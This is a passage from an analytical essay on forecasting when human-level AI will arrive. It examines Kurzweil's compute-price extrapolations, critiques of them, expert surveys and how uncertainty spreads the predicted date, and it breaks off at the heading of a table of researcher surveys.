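Kurzweil's curve for computing power gives about 5 × 10¹⁰ for 2005 and about 10¹⁶ for 2023, an increase of about 220,000-fold. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation, and concludes that "we have kept on schedule". But that increase was about twenty times smaller than the curve implied. An 11,200-fold increase over about 18 years means a doubling every 16 months, while Kurzweil had written in 2005 that the doubling time was about a year. At the slower rate, computing power would reach the curve's 2023 value about six years late. That is a fairly small error for a forecast made 18 years ahead, but growth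 slowed when his theory said it would speed up.

### How Kurzweil gets to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, combines the price of computing with an estimate of the brain and a forecast about neuroscience. The argument for 2029 has five steps, which differ a good deal in how well he can support them:

1. *The price of computing will keep falling along the curve.* He had measurements up to the early 2000s and extrapolated the rest.
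2. *The brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second.* This is an estimate. In 2001 he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ for reproducing what each region of the brain does, and 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron and connection in detail.
3. *Supercomputers will match the brain by 2010, and a $1,000 computer will match it around 2023.* This is arithmetic from the price and the estimate.
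4. *Neuroscience will supply effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.* He had measurements of how fast brain scanning was improving, but assumed that understanding would keep pace.
5. *A computer with this hardware and software will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.* He assumed that a few years would be enough to turn the models into a working mind.

The supercomputers came almost on time. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2011, a year later than he had predicted.

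Kurzweil's date of 2045 is for a different event, the Singularity, when he expects people to merge with AI and become vastly more intelligent. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil estimates that all human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations a second. He expects the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computing by 2030, and $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second soon after. Each year's new computers would then add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷, or 10²⁶, calculations a second, as many as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, each year's new computers would add a billion times as many.

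Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045, when he expects the computing power produced each year to reach a billion times humanity's total. AI Impacts points out that he gives no clear reason why the change would not come in the early 2030s, when annual production equals that total. With annual doubling, choosing a million times instead of a billion would move the date ten years earlier. His own figures also don't quite agree, since *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives around 2049 as the date when $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second. The 2045 date is therefore little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive, which Kurzweil expects in 2029.

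### Why a large error in the brain estimate hardly matters

Critics often objected that nobody knows how much computing the brain does. Kurzweil answers that the date barely depends on it. Suppose the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every year and reaches 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2023. If the brain turns out to need 10¹⁹, a thousand times more, a $1,000 computer will match it in about 2033, ten years later, because ten doublings multiply computing power by 1,024.

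If the estimate is wrong by a factor k and the doubling time is T, the date moves by T × log₂k. A shortfall of a factor of 1,000 delays the date by about 13 years at the 16-month doubling time of the past two decades, and by 20 years if doubling takes two years. The most pessimistic group at Vinge's workshop thought computers might be ten orders of magnitude short, but even that gap would close in about 33 years at one doubling a year. The hardware date is therefore fairly secure if growth continues.

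The software date isn't protected in the same way against underestimating the task, because nobody can express the missing knowledge as a quantity with a known doubling time. Kurzweil noted that the resolution of brain scans and the size of the databases were doubling about every year, and concluded that models of the brain would follow. But twice as much data about the brain doesn't necessarily bring twice as much understanding of it. AI Impacts observes that Kurzweil implies software will develop fast in some sense, but that he never measures this in years or compares it with the hardware. If understanding grew by the same amount each year instead of doubling, underestimating the task by a factor of 1,000 would turn a wait of 20 years into one of 20,000.

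Kurzweil knew that the software was the weaker half of his case. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accepted his hardware forecast, but that whether the software would exist was "more controversial".

### Whether brain science could supply the software

In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software step of Kurzweil's argument in an article for *Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level software requires either understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by 2045.

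Their main point was what they called the *complexity brake*. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they often find it more complicated than they had thought, and each further advance takes more work. According to a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more". This contradicts the assumption in Kurzweil's model that knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get. If they were right, the tools of neuroscience could improve exponentially while understanding of the brain grew slowly.

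Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen and Greaves had greatly overstated the brain's complexity. A baby's brain grows from instructions in the genome, which is small. In 2001 Kurzweil had estimated that, without its repetitions, the genome describes the brain's initial design in about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of a word processor of the time. In 2011 he put it at about 50 million. The genome has no room for a separate design for each of the trillions of connections in an adult brain, so they must come from a much smaller number of patterns, which the brain repeats many times and then adjusts through experience.

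This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the brain contains a trillion unrelated mechanisms, but it doesn't show that scientists will understand the brain quickly. A short description can take a very long time to find, and Turing's 1950 estimate of the programming work didn't account for this either. The genome also works only inside a living cell, which supplies chemistry that the genome doesn't describe.

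Another defender, Cannon (2011), argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that nobody has to understand the brain, because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument and compared it to simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. The evidence since then favours Allen and Greaves. Biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and most of their connections in 1986, and nobody has yet used it to reproduce everything the worm does. A complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024, but that brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has several hundred thousand times as many.

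Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected to the structure of the argument in 2006. He argued that to show AI will succeed, Kurzweil needed to show that people will find the right programs, and falling hardware prices can't show that. Kurzweil had given a great deal of evidence about hardware, which few people disputed, but much less about finding the programs, which would decide the date. McDermott did not claim that AI was impossible or far away.

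Kurzweil had tried to answer this kind of criticism in advance. In a section of his 2005 book, he argued that software had improved quickly too and that the brain is the ultimate source of intelligent algorithms. He could point to some early successes in modeling the brain. By 2001 Lloyd Watts had built a working model of part of the human auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds, and by 2005 Kurzweil counted models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected a detailed understanding of all of them by about 2025, but neuroscientists didn't have one by then. McDermott's objection therefore still holds against the argument as Kurzweil made it, even though AI advanced a great deal in those years by other methods.

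### Growth that levels off

Besides the graph of computing prices, Kurzweil's 2005 book plots milestones in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer, and shows the gaps between them shrinking at an accelerating rate. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts technological change and had compiled one of the lists of milestones Kurzweil used, objected that such lists depend on what their compilers consider important. People remember more about recent centuries and find more in them worth listing, so the milestones bunch together near the present whether or not progress is speeding up.

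Kurzweil responded that he had combined fifteen separate lists and that all of them showed acceleration. Using many lists reduces the effect of any one author's quirks, but all fifteen authors are modern and may all give too much weight to the recent past.

Modis also argued that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which looks like an exponential only in its early part. The standard S-curve is P = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and t₀ the time when P reaches half of K. When P reaches a tenth of K, an exponential fitted to the earliest data is only about 11% too high. An error of that size would be invisible on Kurzweil's graphs, where each step up the scale is a factor of ten or more. Past data could therefore fit his curve very well even if a ceiling were close.

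In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil replies that he expects each technology to level off, but that new ones have kept the overall trend going at least four times. This is a reasonable argument for expecting another change of technology, but it doesn't guarantee that one will come in time. Computing has become thousands of times cheaper since 2005, with no levelling off, but the price has fallen more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. The gains have come mostly from better silicon chips that do many calculations at once, rather than from nanotubes.

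Modis's criticism matters less for 2029 than for 2045. The 2029 date is based on the price of computing, which is much less a matter of judgement than a list of milestones, and it requires the trend to continue for only about two decades after 2005. The 2045 date requires about two more decades of accelerating growth, during which the computing that $1,000 buys would rise from the equivalent of one brain to that of ten billion.

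### The bet with Kapor, and Kurzweil's record

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the winner's chosen non-profit organisation. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, feeling emotions and living among other people, and that a machine that had only read about these things would eventually reveal that it was not human.

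The two men agreed on much stricter rules than Turing's. Each of three judges interviews a computer and three humans by text, spending two hours on each candidate. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the humans. GPT-4.5's success in 2025 came in five-minute conversations, so it doesn't settle the bet. A win for Kurzweil wouldn't show that HLMI had arrived either, because a text conversation doesn't test physical work or the ability to carry out a project lasting months.

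Kurzweil's 1999 book also made long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, whose accuracy gives some idea of how well his method works. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them. Of the 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and in the rest the volunteers couldn't decide. Kurzweil rated himself much higher in his own 2010 review, where he classed 127 of 147 predictions from his books, or 86%, as entirely or essentially correct.

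The predictions for 2019 did worse. In 2020 Armstrong divided them into 105 statements and collected judgements from 34 volunteers. About a quarter of the judgements were "true" or "weakly true", and slightly more than half were "false". In one of the clearest failures, Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) gives the figure for the United States as 78.9 years.

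Getting two fifths of such specific predictions right after ten years is respectable, but Kurzweil's accuracy fell over the next ten, which is a reason for caution about a date he first gave thirty years ahead. The comparison isn't exact, because the Turing test prediction is only about what a machine can do, while many of the failed predictions were about what people would buy and use. Those can fail even when the technology exists.

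Kurzweil has not changed the year. COSM's *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil We Will Merge with Computers by 2045* reports that he repeated at a 2019 conference that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a June 2024 interview with the *Guardian*, he also gave 2029 for AGI, which he defined as AI that can do everything any human can do, but better. He allowed that the best people might stay ahead in a few skills for some years after that. AGI by this definition is a much harder milestone than passing the Turing test, so his prediction has become bolder.

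### If the date proves nearly right

If a machine wins the bet in 2029, or comes close to human level across most intellectual work, Kurzweil will deserve credit for expecting this when most people thought it absurd. But that wouldn't prove his argument was sound, because much of the progress since 2005 has come by a route he gave less weight.

Kurzweil called reverse-engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario" for obtaining the software. Developers made the language models that revived interest in his date by training artificial neural networks, which are only loosely inspired by biology, on enormous quantities of text, not by scanning brains. They also used far more expensive computers than the $1,000 machines in his forecast. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on data centres, so the computing power available for a single system has grown much faster than the price of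 computing has fallen.

Some of Kurzweil's other ideas fit what happened better. He wrote in 2001 that people could train very large neural networks to understand language and learn from documents. He expected computers to read and understand text on their own by the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read all the world's literature. This is a fair outline of how language models learn, and his date was only a few years early. But he gave this method as one possibility among several, and did not use it to calculate when a computer would pass the Turing test.

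Moravec's argument from 1998 best fits what has happened. He claimed that AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do, because powerful machines let researchers replace hand-written rules with programs that learn. His example was software for reading printed text. At 10 million instructions a second, it relied on shapes that programmers had described, and above 100 million it could learn unusual typefaces from examples. On this view, researchers don't have to understand intelligence before they build it, which answers part of the objection from Allen and Greaves. It also explains why cheap computing could matter so much even though neuroscience contributed little.

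Moravec's claim supports the general expectation that more computing power brings more capable AI, but it doesn't support 2029 in particular. To justify that date, someone would have to know how much computing a learning program needs to reach human level. Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a brain, not to train a system to do what an adult brain can do. Training could take many orders of magnitude more or less computing than he would have guessed.

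## Why the date is harder to establish than the possibility

In a 2009 online video, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, discussed its future with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky thought it fairly obvious that people would build an AI able to improve itself within one to ten decades. Aaronson accepted that the laws of physics allow machines as far above people as people are above ants, and he knew of no reason in principle why people would never build one. But he thought "a few thousand years" was a more reasonable estimate. Their estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, even though they agreed that such a machine was possible.

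In *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be 70% confident that human-level AI would come within 30 years, or 70% confident that it would take more than 100. He thought this narrowed his own forecast "quite a lot", but forecasters with median dates of 2025 and 2150 could both meet these conditions.

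Between about 2007 and 2017, several writers who took human-level AI seriously came to a similar view, that it might well arrive within decades but that nobody could predict the year by extrapolating a curve. Yudkowsky had once been much more confident about the date. In 1999, aged nineteen, he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that would improve itself far beyond human level. By 2007 he distinguished Kurzweil's claim that smooth curves let people predict the date from I. J. Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would soon far surpass people. Good's claim doesn't depend on such curves and could be true whatever the date.

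In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he did not consider hardware trends a good guide to when it would arrive. He would have been surprised to see it within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom saw a fairly sizeable chance of it by mid-century, but also took seriously the chance that it would come considerably sooner or much later.

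None of them had new doubts about whether human-level AI was possible. But estimating a date also requires quantities, and we can't get most of them from the example of the human brain.

### The three factors

In 2021 Yudkowsky gave a detailed account of what is missing, as part of an attack on a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of AGI depends on three factors:

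- *Available computing power*, which grows fairly steadily and is easy to graph.
- *Knowledge of cognition and algorithms*, which also grows, but at a rate that is much harder to measure.
- *The computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge*, about which he thought people know almost nothing.

The computing power needed to build human-level AI falls as we learn more about intelligence. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer and no idea how minds work might have had no better plan than to imitate evolution, breeding programs until some became intelligent. By one estimate, this would take about 10⁴³ operations. Someone who understood intelligence thoroughly could probably build a human-level mind with less computing power than a brain uses. Most nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to rely on huge numbers of them working at once, while a computer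 chip can carry out billions of steps a second, one after another.

On this account, human-level AI becomes possible to build when the rising supply of computing power meets the falling requirement. This is a good reason to expect it eventually, even for someone who has no idea how it will work. But to find the year, a forecaster has to know how high the requirement is now and how fast it is falling. Kurzweil had a good graph of the supply, but the computing power one brain uses is not the same as the computing power needed to build human-level AI.

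Even an exact rate of progress doesn't give a date unless the starting point is also known. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the law is exactly true and the smartest person alive has an IQ of 190, the danger begins in 15 years if the minimum is now 200, but in 90 years if it is now 250.

The computing power required for human-level AI can also change in ways that hardware trends don't show. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict how customers would rate films. The leading entry in 2007 averaged the results of 107 separate models. Its designers could not just train one much larger model, because researchers had no standard way to turn much more computing power into better results, and neural networks with many layers hardly worked. With the methods of 2007,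 perhaps no realistic amount of computing power would have produced human-level AI. Within a few years researchers had learned to train deep networks, and extra computing power became far more useful.

A defender of Moravec could answer that the brain's computing power is still evidence of how much human-level AI needs, because evolution had no foresight, and engineers with the same computing power ought to be able to work out how to produce intelligence with it. Yudkowsky replies that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a machine with 20 watts. He thinks brains and AI systems use computation as differently as they use energy.

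The comparison with energy goes too far, because extra computing power has repeatedly made AI systems more capable, whereas extra electricity does nothing on its own. The brain estimate is therefore evidence, though weak, about how much computing power human-level AI requires. It suggests roughly how much is enough for someone who knows how to use it, but sets no upper limit on how much people with less knowledge might need.

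### How far an unknown requirement spreads the date

Uncertainty about how much effective compute human-level AI requires can be converted into a range of years. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Suppose the best system today has one unit of effective compute, and human-level AI needs between 100 and 100 million units. The requirement is then uncertain by six orders of magnitude.

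| Growth of effective compute | Earliest date | Latest date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 2 years | 4 years away | 16 years away | 12 years |
| Tenfold every 10 years | 20 years away | 80 years away | 60 years |

Kurzweil argued that a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would hardly change his predicted date, but that was only because he expected computing power to grow rapidly. When growth is five times slower, the same error shifts the date by five times as many years.

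The rate of growth is uncertain too. Rapid growth in effective compute comes partly from companies spending more on each system, and spending can't grow tenfold every few years for long before it exceeds the world economy's output. Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold every two years for eight years and then tenfold every ten years. A requirement of 100 units would still be met in four years, but a requirement of 100 million units would take 48 years, because the fast period supplies only the first four orders of magnitude. A forecaster who doesn't know when growth will slow has to allow for everything between these cases and the ones in the table.

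These calculations treat the requirement for human-level AI as a fixed amount of effective compute, so the growth rate of effective compute has to include all progress in algorithms. They only work if someone can measure that progress.

### Attempts to measure the pace of research

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records of how fast algorithms had improved at solving logic puzzles, playing games, factoring numbers, simulating physics, planning industrial operations and machine learning. Where possible, she subtracted the improvement that faster hardware could explain. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and hardware seemed to account for about half of this. Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, again with about half due to hardware.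 Overall, the gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

Estimates of how fast software improves depend heavily on the choice of problems. In annual or biennial competitions, programs for certain logic puzzles improved by only 5 to 15% a year. Examples chosen in hindsight can show much larger gains. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed about 43,000. Grace trusted competitions more than such examples, and warned that whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than the abilities people care about.

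*Why does hardware grow like algorithms?* (2013), by the economist Robin Hanson, discusses a possible reason that hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates. Researchers may always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but be unable to try most of them until computers become fast enough. If he is right, knowledge partly follows hardware, and Yudkowsky's second factor is less mysterious than it looks. The evidence for this is only suggestive, since two quantities can grow at similar rates for unrelated reasons. Even if Hanson is right, the requirement itself would still be unknown.

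Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI later made a similar measurement for neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), they calculated how much computation it took to train a program to recognise images as well as AlexNet, which won a well-known competition in 2012. By 2019 the same result took 44 times less computation, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved only 11-fold in that time.

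All these measurements compare how much computation an old method and a new one need to achieve the same result, so they cover only things that programs could already do. Nobody in 2012 or 2019 had a method for producing human-level AI with any known amount of computation, so there was no starting figure to compare with a later one. A forecaster can assume that algorithms for human-level AI are improving at the same rate as those for recognising images, but no measurement of this kind can confirm it.

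Some of the missing knowledge may also consist of a few difficult discoveries, which Muehlhauser compared to open problems in mathematics. Even a leading mathematician can misjudge the order in which such problems will be solved. In the early 1920s David Hilbert reportedly told an audience that all of them would probably see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The third proof came within a few years, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

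This comparison has limits, because most of the improvements Grace found were small and followed a fairly smooth curve from year to year. But even smooth progress can change speed. Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI listed events that might speed up AI research, such as a breakthrough in neuroscience or a race like the one that followed Sputnik, and others that might slow it, such as a social collapse or a growing reluctance to build such machines. By 2016 he thought one of the accelerating events might be under way. He reported the AI researcher Stuart Russell's estimate that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the field began.

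### Asking researchers how far they have come

Hanson tried a more direct approach. He had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, and at a conference in 2012 he considered how far the field had come since then. He published the results in *AI Progress Estimate*, which he kept updating until 2017. He guessed that in twenty years his own area, which applies probability theory to AI, had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. He then asked experienced researchers in other areas the same question whenever he met them. He asked about each area as people had understood it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick a new topic just because it had gone well.

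If an area covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years at the same rate, so 380 years remain. The last column of the table applies this calculation to some of the answers.

| Researcher | Area | Year of answer | Distance covered in 20 years | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 2012 | 5% | 380 years |
| Murray Shanahan | Representing knowledge | 2012 | 10% | 180 years |
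| Claire Cardie | Processing language | 2013 | 20% | 80 years |
| Boi Faltings | Satisfying constraints | 2013 | Already past human level | None |
| Aaron Dollar | Grasping objects with robots | 2014 | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 years |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | Less than 0.5% | More than 3,980 years |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries, if progress continued at the same rate. He later wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a magazine's collection of expert answers, that AGI probably won't arrive until 2150.

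The same method gives very different dates when other people answer. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compared the answers Hanson collected with those of 107 machine learning researchers asked a similar question in 2016. Counted from 2020, the median time to human-level AI was 372 years for Hanson's group and 36 years for the 2016 group. Within the 2016 group, the median was 142 years for the eight researchers with at least twenty years in their area and 24 years for those with less than ten. Experienced researchers may have had a better sense of how slow progress usually is. Or progress may have sped up, so that newer researchers had seen mostly the fast part, and 67% of the 2016 respondents said their area was accelerating.

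### Whether "5% of the way" has a meaning

Researchers can measure the progress AI has made towards human-level reasoning, but they mostly don't know how much more is needed, so they can't say what fraction of the way it has come. They are like someone walking to a town of unknown location, who can count the kilometres covered but can't turn them into a percentage of the journey.

Even when human-level performance is known, the percentage of progress towards it depends on how progress is measured. Suppose that a speech-recognition program used to get 80% of words wrong and now gets 42% wrong, and that people get 4% wrong. The error rate has fallen by 38 of the 76 points it needs to fall, so the program is halfway there. But if each halving of the errors is about equally hard, the program has completed less than one of the 4.3 halvings it needs, and is about 22% of the way. Grace made a similar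 point about chess. Each time a program's speed doubles, it examines twice as many positions, but its rating rises by a roughly constant number of points, so progress can look explosive when measured by positions and steady when measured by rating.

Extrapolating on the wrong scale can give a very wrong answer. A dollar that earns 10% compound interest a year takes about 121 years to become $100,000 and about 145 years to become a million. Someone who saw the first $100,000 accumulate and assumed the rest would come at the same average number of dollars per year would expect to wait another 1,087 years, when the actual wait is about 24.

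AI research may resemble the savings account, because the resources behind it have grown exponentially. Mark Xu raised this objection in 2021, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. If computing power for AI grew about a thousandfold in the twenty years that Hanson asked about, "the same rate of progress" means a thousandfold increase every twenty years. After 372 years, computing power would have grown by a factor of about 10⁵⁶. That is far more than evolution would have needed to produce human intelligence, so it can't be a sensible estimate of what human-level AI requires. Xu concluded that researchers' percentages will rise faster and faster as resources grow.

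Hanson himself suggests that faster hardware lets researchers find better algorithms. This fits poorly with one answer he could give, which is that computing power isn't what limits AI and that even 10⁵⁶ times as much would achieve little without the right ideas.

Progress since then also counts against the straight-line extrapolation, at least for language. Cardie's answer in 2013 implied that programs would reach human level in about 2093, but by 2023 it was hard to name a standard language task on which the best models were clearly worse than people. Mitchell's area included analogy puzzles in which a solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another in the same way. In an informal test about ten years after her answer, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI got nine out of ten right. Robotic grasping has progressed more slowly, and a few puzzles don't cover everything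 people do with analogies. Still, the extrapolation was wrong by decades about language, so it gives little reason to believe that the other areas will take centuries.

In 1983 Hanson read about impressive new AI programs, decided that machines must be close to human level, and gave up physics to work on AI. He later realised that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950, and concluded that people "are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain." This is a fair warning against excitement over the latest system. But his survey asked people to judge the same kind of distance, so the warning also applies to his estimate of centuries.

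### Why experience doesn't make experts good at this

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein identified two conditions for trusting expert judgement. The situation has to contain regular signs of what will happen next, and the expert has to have had long practice with quick and clear feedback. Experienced firefighters and nurses can meet both, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters usually can't. James Shanteau had earlier found good judgement among weather forecasters, astronomers and livestock judges, and poor judgement among stockbrokers and parole officers.

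A weather forecaster can make a prediction every day and check it the next. An AI researcher who predicts human-level AI in 30 years may never see the outcome, and would get feedback only once. Researchers quickly find out whether a new training method works, and many are very good at judging that, but this doesn't give them practice at estimating how many unknown problems remain. The comparison by Armstrong and Sotala can't confirm that researchers are poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because of the misread spreadsheet, so that conclusion depends on research into other kinds of experts.

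People who have no real basis for a date may choose one that sounds reasonable. Muehlhauser suggested that forecasters without a clear path to a technology tend to put it 10 to 50 years away. Less than 10 seems too soon when nobody knows how to build it, and more than 50 seems overconfident when nobody can name a specific obstacle. He also noticed that when he changed someone's mind about an important argument, such as how much weight to give failed predictions, their date rarely moved, so the argument may not have been the basis for it.

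Armstrong and colleagues found models more reliable than expert judgement, and chess is a good example. David Levy asked 43 participants at the 1989 computer chess world championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Only one gave the correct year, 1997. Thirteen guessed between 1992 and 1995, 28 guessed between 1998 and 2056, and one said never. Kurzweil instead extended the trend in chess ratings, and his prediction was within about a year of the correct date.

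The chess forecast worked because programs were rated on the same scale as the world champion. Their ratings had risen steadily for decades, and the champion's rating was public. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that a similar forecast of human-level AI would need a measure that improves predictably and that implies human-level AI once it reaches a certain value. He knew of no measure that met both conditions.

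### Surprise in the other direction

Experts who can't judge how far away a technology is may also greatly overestimate the distance. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested a glider that produced far less lift than they had calculated. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur recalled telling his brother Orville at the time that people would not fly for fifty years. In the autumn of 1901 they built a small wind tunnel, found that the published figures they had used were unreliable and made their own measurements. They flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Few people knew more about the problem in 1901 than Wilbur, but he couldn't tell that what he was missing would take only months to find.

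In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, which was to fire particles at atoms. Most of the particles missed, so the process used much more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of another method, in which each transformed atom would release neutrons that transformed more atoms. Nobody yet knew that uranium could do this, since chemists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, a little over nine years after Rutherford's speech.

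Yudkowsky used both men as examples in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He argued that when experts call a technology fifty years away, they often mean that they don't see how to build it, which feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. They may also be judging the difficulty by their present tools. Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

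A panel of leading AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, was once asked to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One chose Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. Programs at the time got 50 to 60% right, and the researcher was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% in two years. The prediction was correct, but programs passed 90% within about a year after that. Experts who hesitate to say what will be impossible two years ahead don't have a strong basis for making the same kind of prediction about the next thirty years.

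Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so the cases can't show how often experts are surprised in this way. Fusion power and most early predictions about AI would make an equally good list of cases where people expected success too soon. His example of Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, is weaker because things with a 10% chance do happen. Once Fermi was leading the work, he also knew well in advance that success was near. The people with the most information about a project may therefore get some warning when outsiders don't.

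The cases do show that an expert's failure to see a way forward is weak evidence about the date. Suppose experts say "fifty years" in 90% of the years when a technology is far away, and in 70% of the years when it is two years away. Someone who gave it a 10% chance of being two years away, and otherwise thought it was far off, should lower that chance only to about 8% after hearing experts say "fifty years".

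### What uncertainty about the date implies

A forecaster can spread their probability over many years and still be extremely confident that AI will not arrive soon. Yudkowsky made this point in reply to an argument that is sometimes used to turn an uncertain date into a distant one. According to that argument, anyone who might be wrong about when AI will arrive should spread their probability over more years, which moves the median date later because there are many more years after the next few than within them. Yudkowsky gave the extreme example of a forecast with a median date 50,000 years away, which usually implies about a 99% chance that AI will not arrive in the next thousand years.

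Greater uncertainty can make early arrival more likely. Suppose a forecaster has a median of 30 years, with a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives within 10 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 90. She then decides she was overconfident and widens the forecast by the same factor in both directions, so that she now gives a 10% chance to arrival within 5 years and a 10% chance to a wait of more than 180.[^] The median is still 30 years, but the chance of arrival within 10 years has risen from 10% to about 22%, and so has the chance of a wait of more than 90 years.

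Uncertainty about the date does not make every year equally likely. Nobody can give the same probability to each of an endless series of years, because the total would be either zero or infinite. Someone who spreads the probability evenly over the next thousand years gives human-level AI only a 3% chance of arriving in the next thirty, which is a confident claim even though they meant to express ignorance.

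Some years are more likely than others even when every order of magnitude is equally likely to contain the requirement. In the earlier example, the requirement lies between 100 units and 100 million, and growth slows after eight years. If the six orders of magnitude in that range are equally likely, each has a probability of one sixth. Effective compute at first crosses one order of magnitude every two years, so each year between years four and eight has about an 8% chance of being the arrival year. After that, crossing one takes ten years, and the chance falls to less than 2% a year. The median is 18 years away, although the most likely years are all within the next eight.

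A forecaster can therefore rule out some dates without knowing the right one. In 2016 Muehlhauser listed abilities that AI systems seemed to lack, such as long-term memory and planning at several levels of detail, and confidently predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years. He admitted relying partly on gut feeling, but by his own demanding definition he was right. In 2021 Yudkowsky declined to give even a median year because he feared that a stated number would be worse than his intuition, though he conceded that his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

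## What AI researchers have answered in surveys since 2012

A single researcher's date for human-level AI may be little more than a guess, but many guesses can still be useful if the ones that are too early roughly cancel the ones that are too late. This is the main reason to survey researchers. The surveys since 2012 have been much larger than Michie's 1972 poll.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AI Impacts has since run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran the fourth in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The last two columns of the table give the year by which each survey's combined answer reaches a 50% chance.

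| Survey | Who was asked | Answers | Milestone | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
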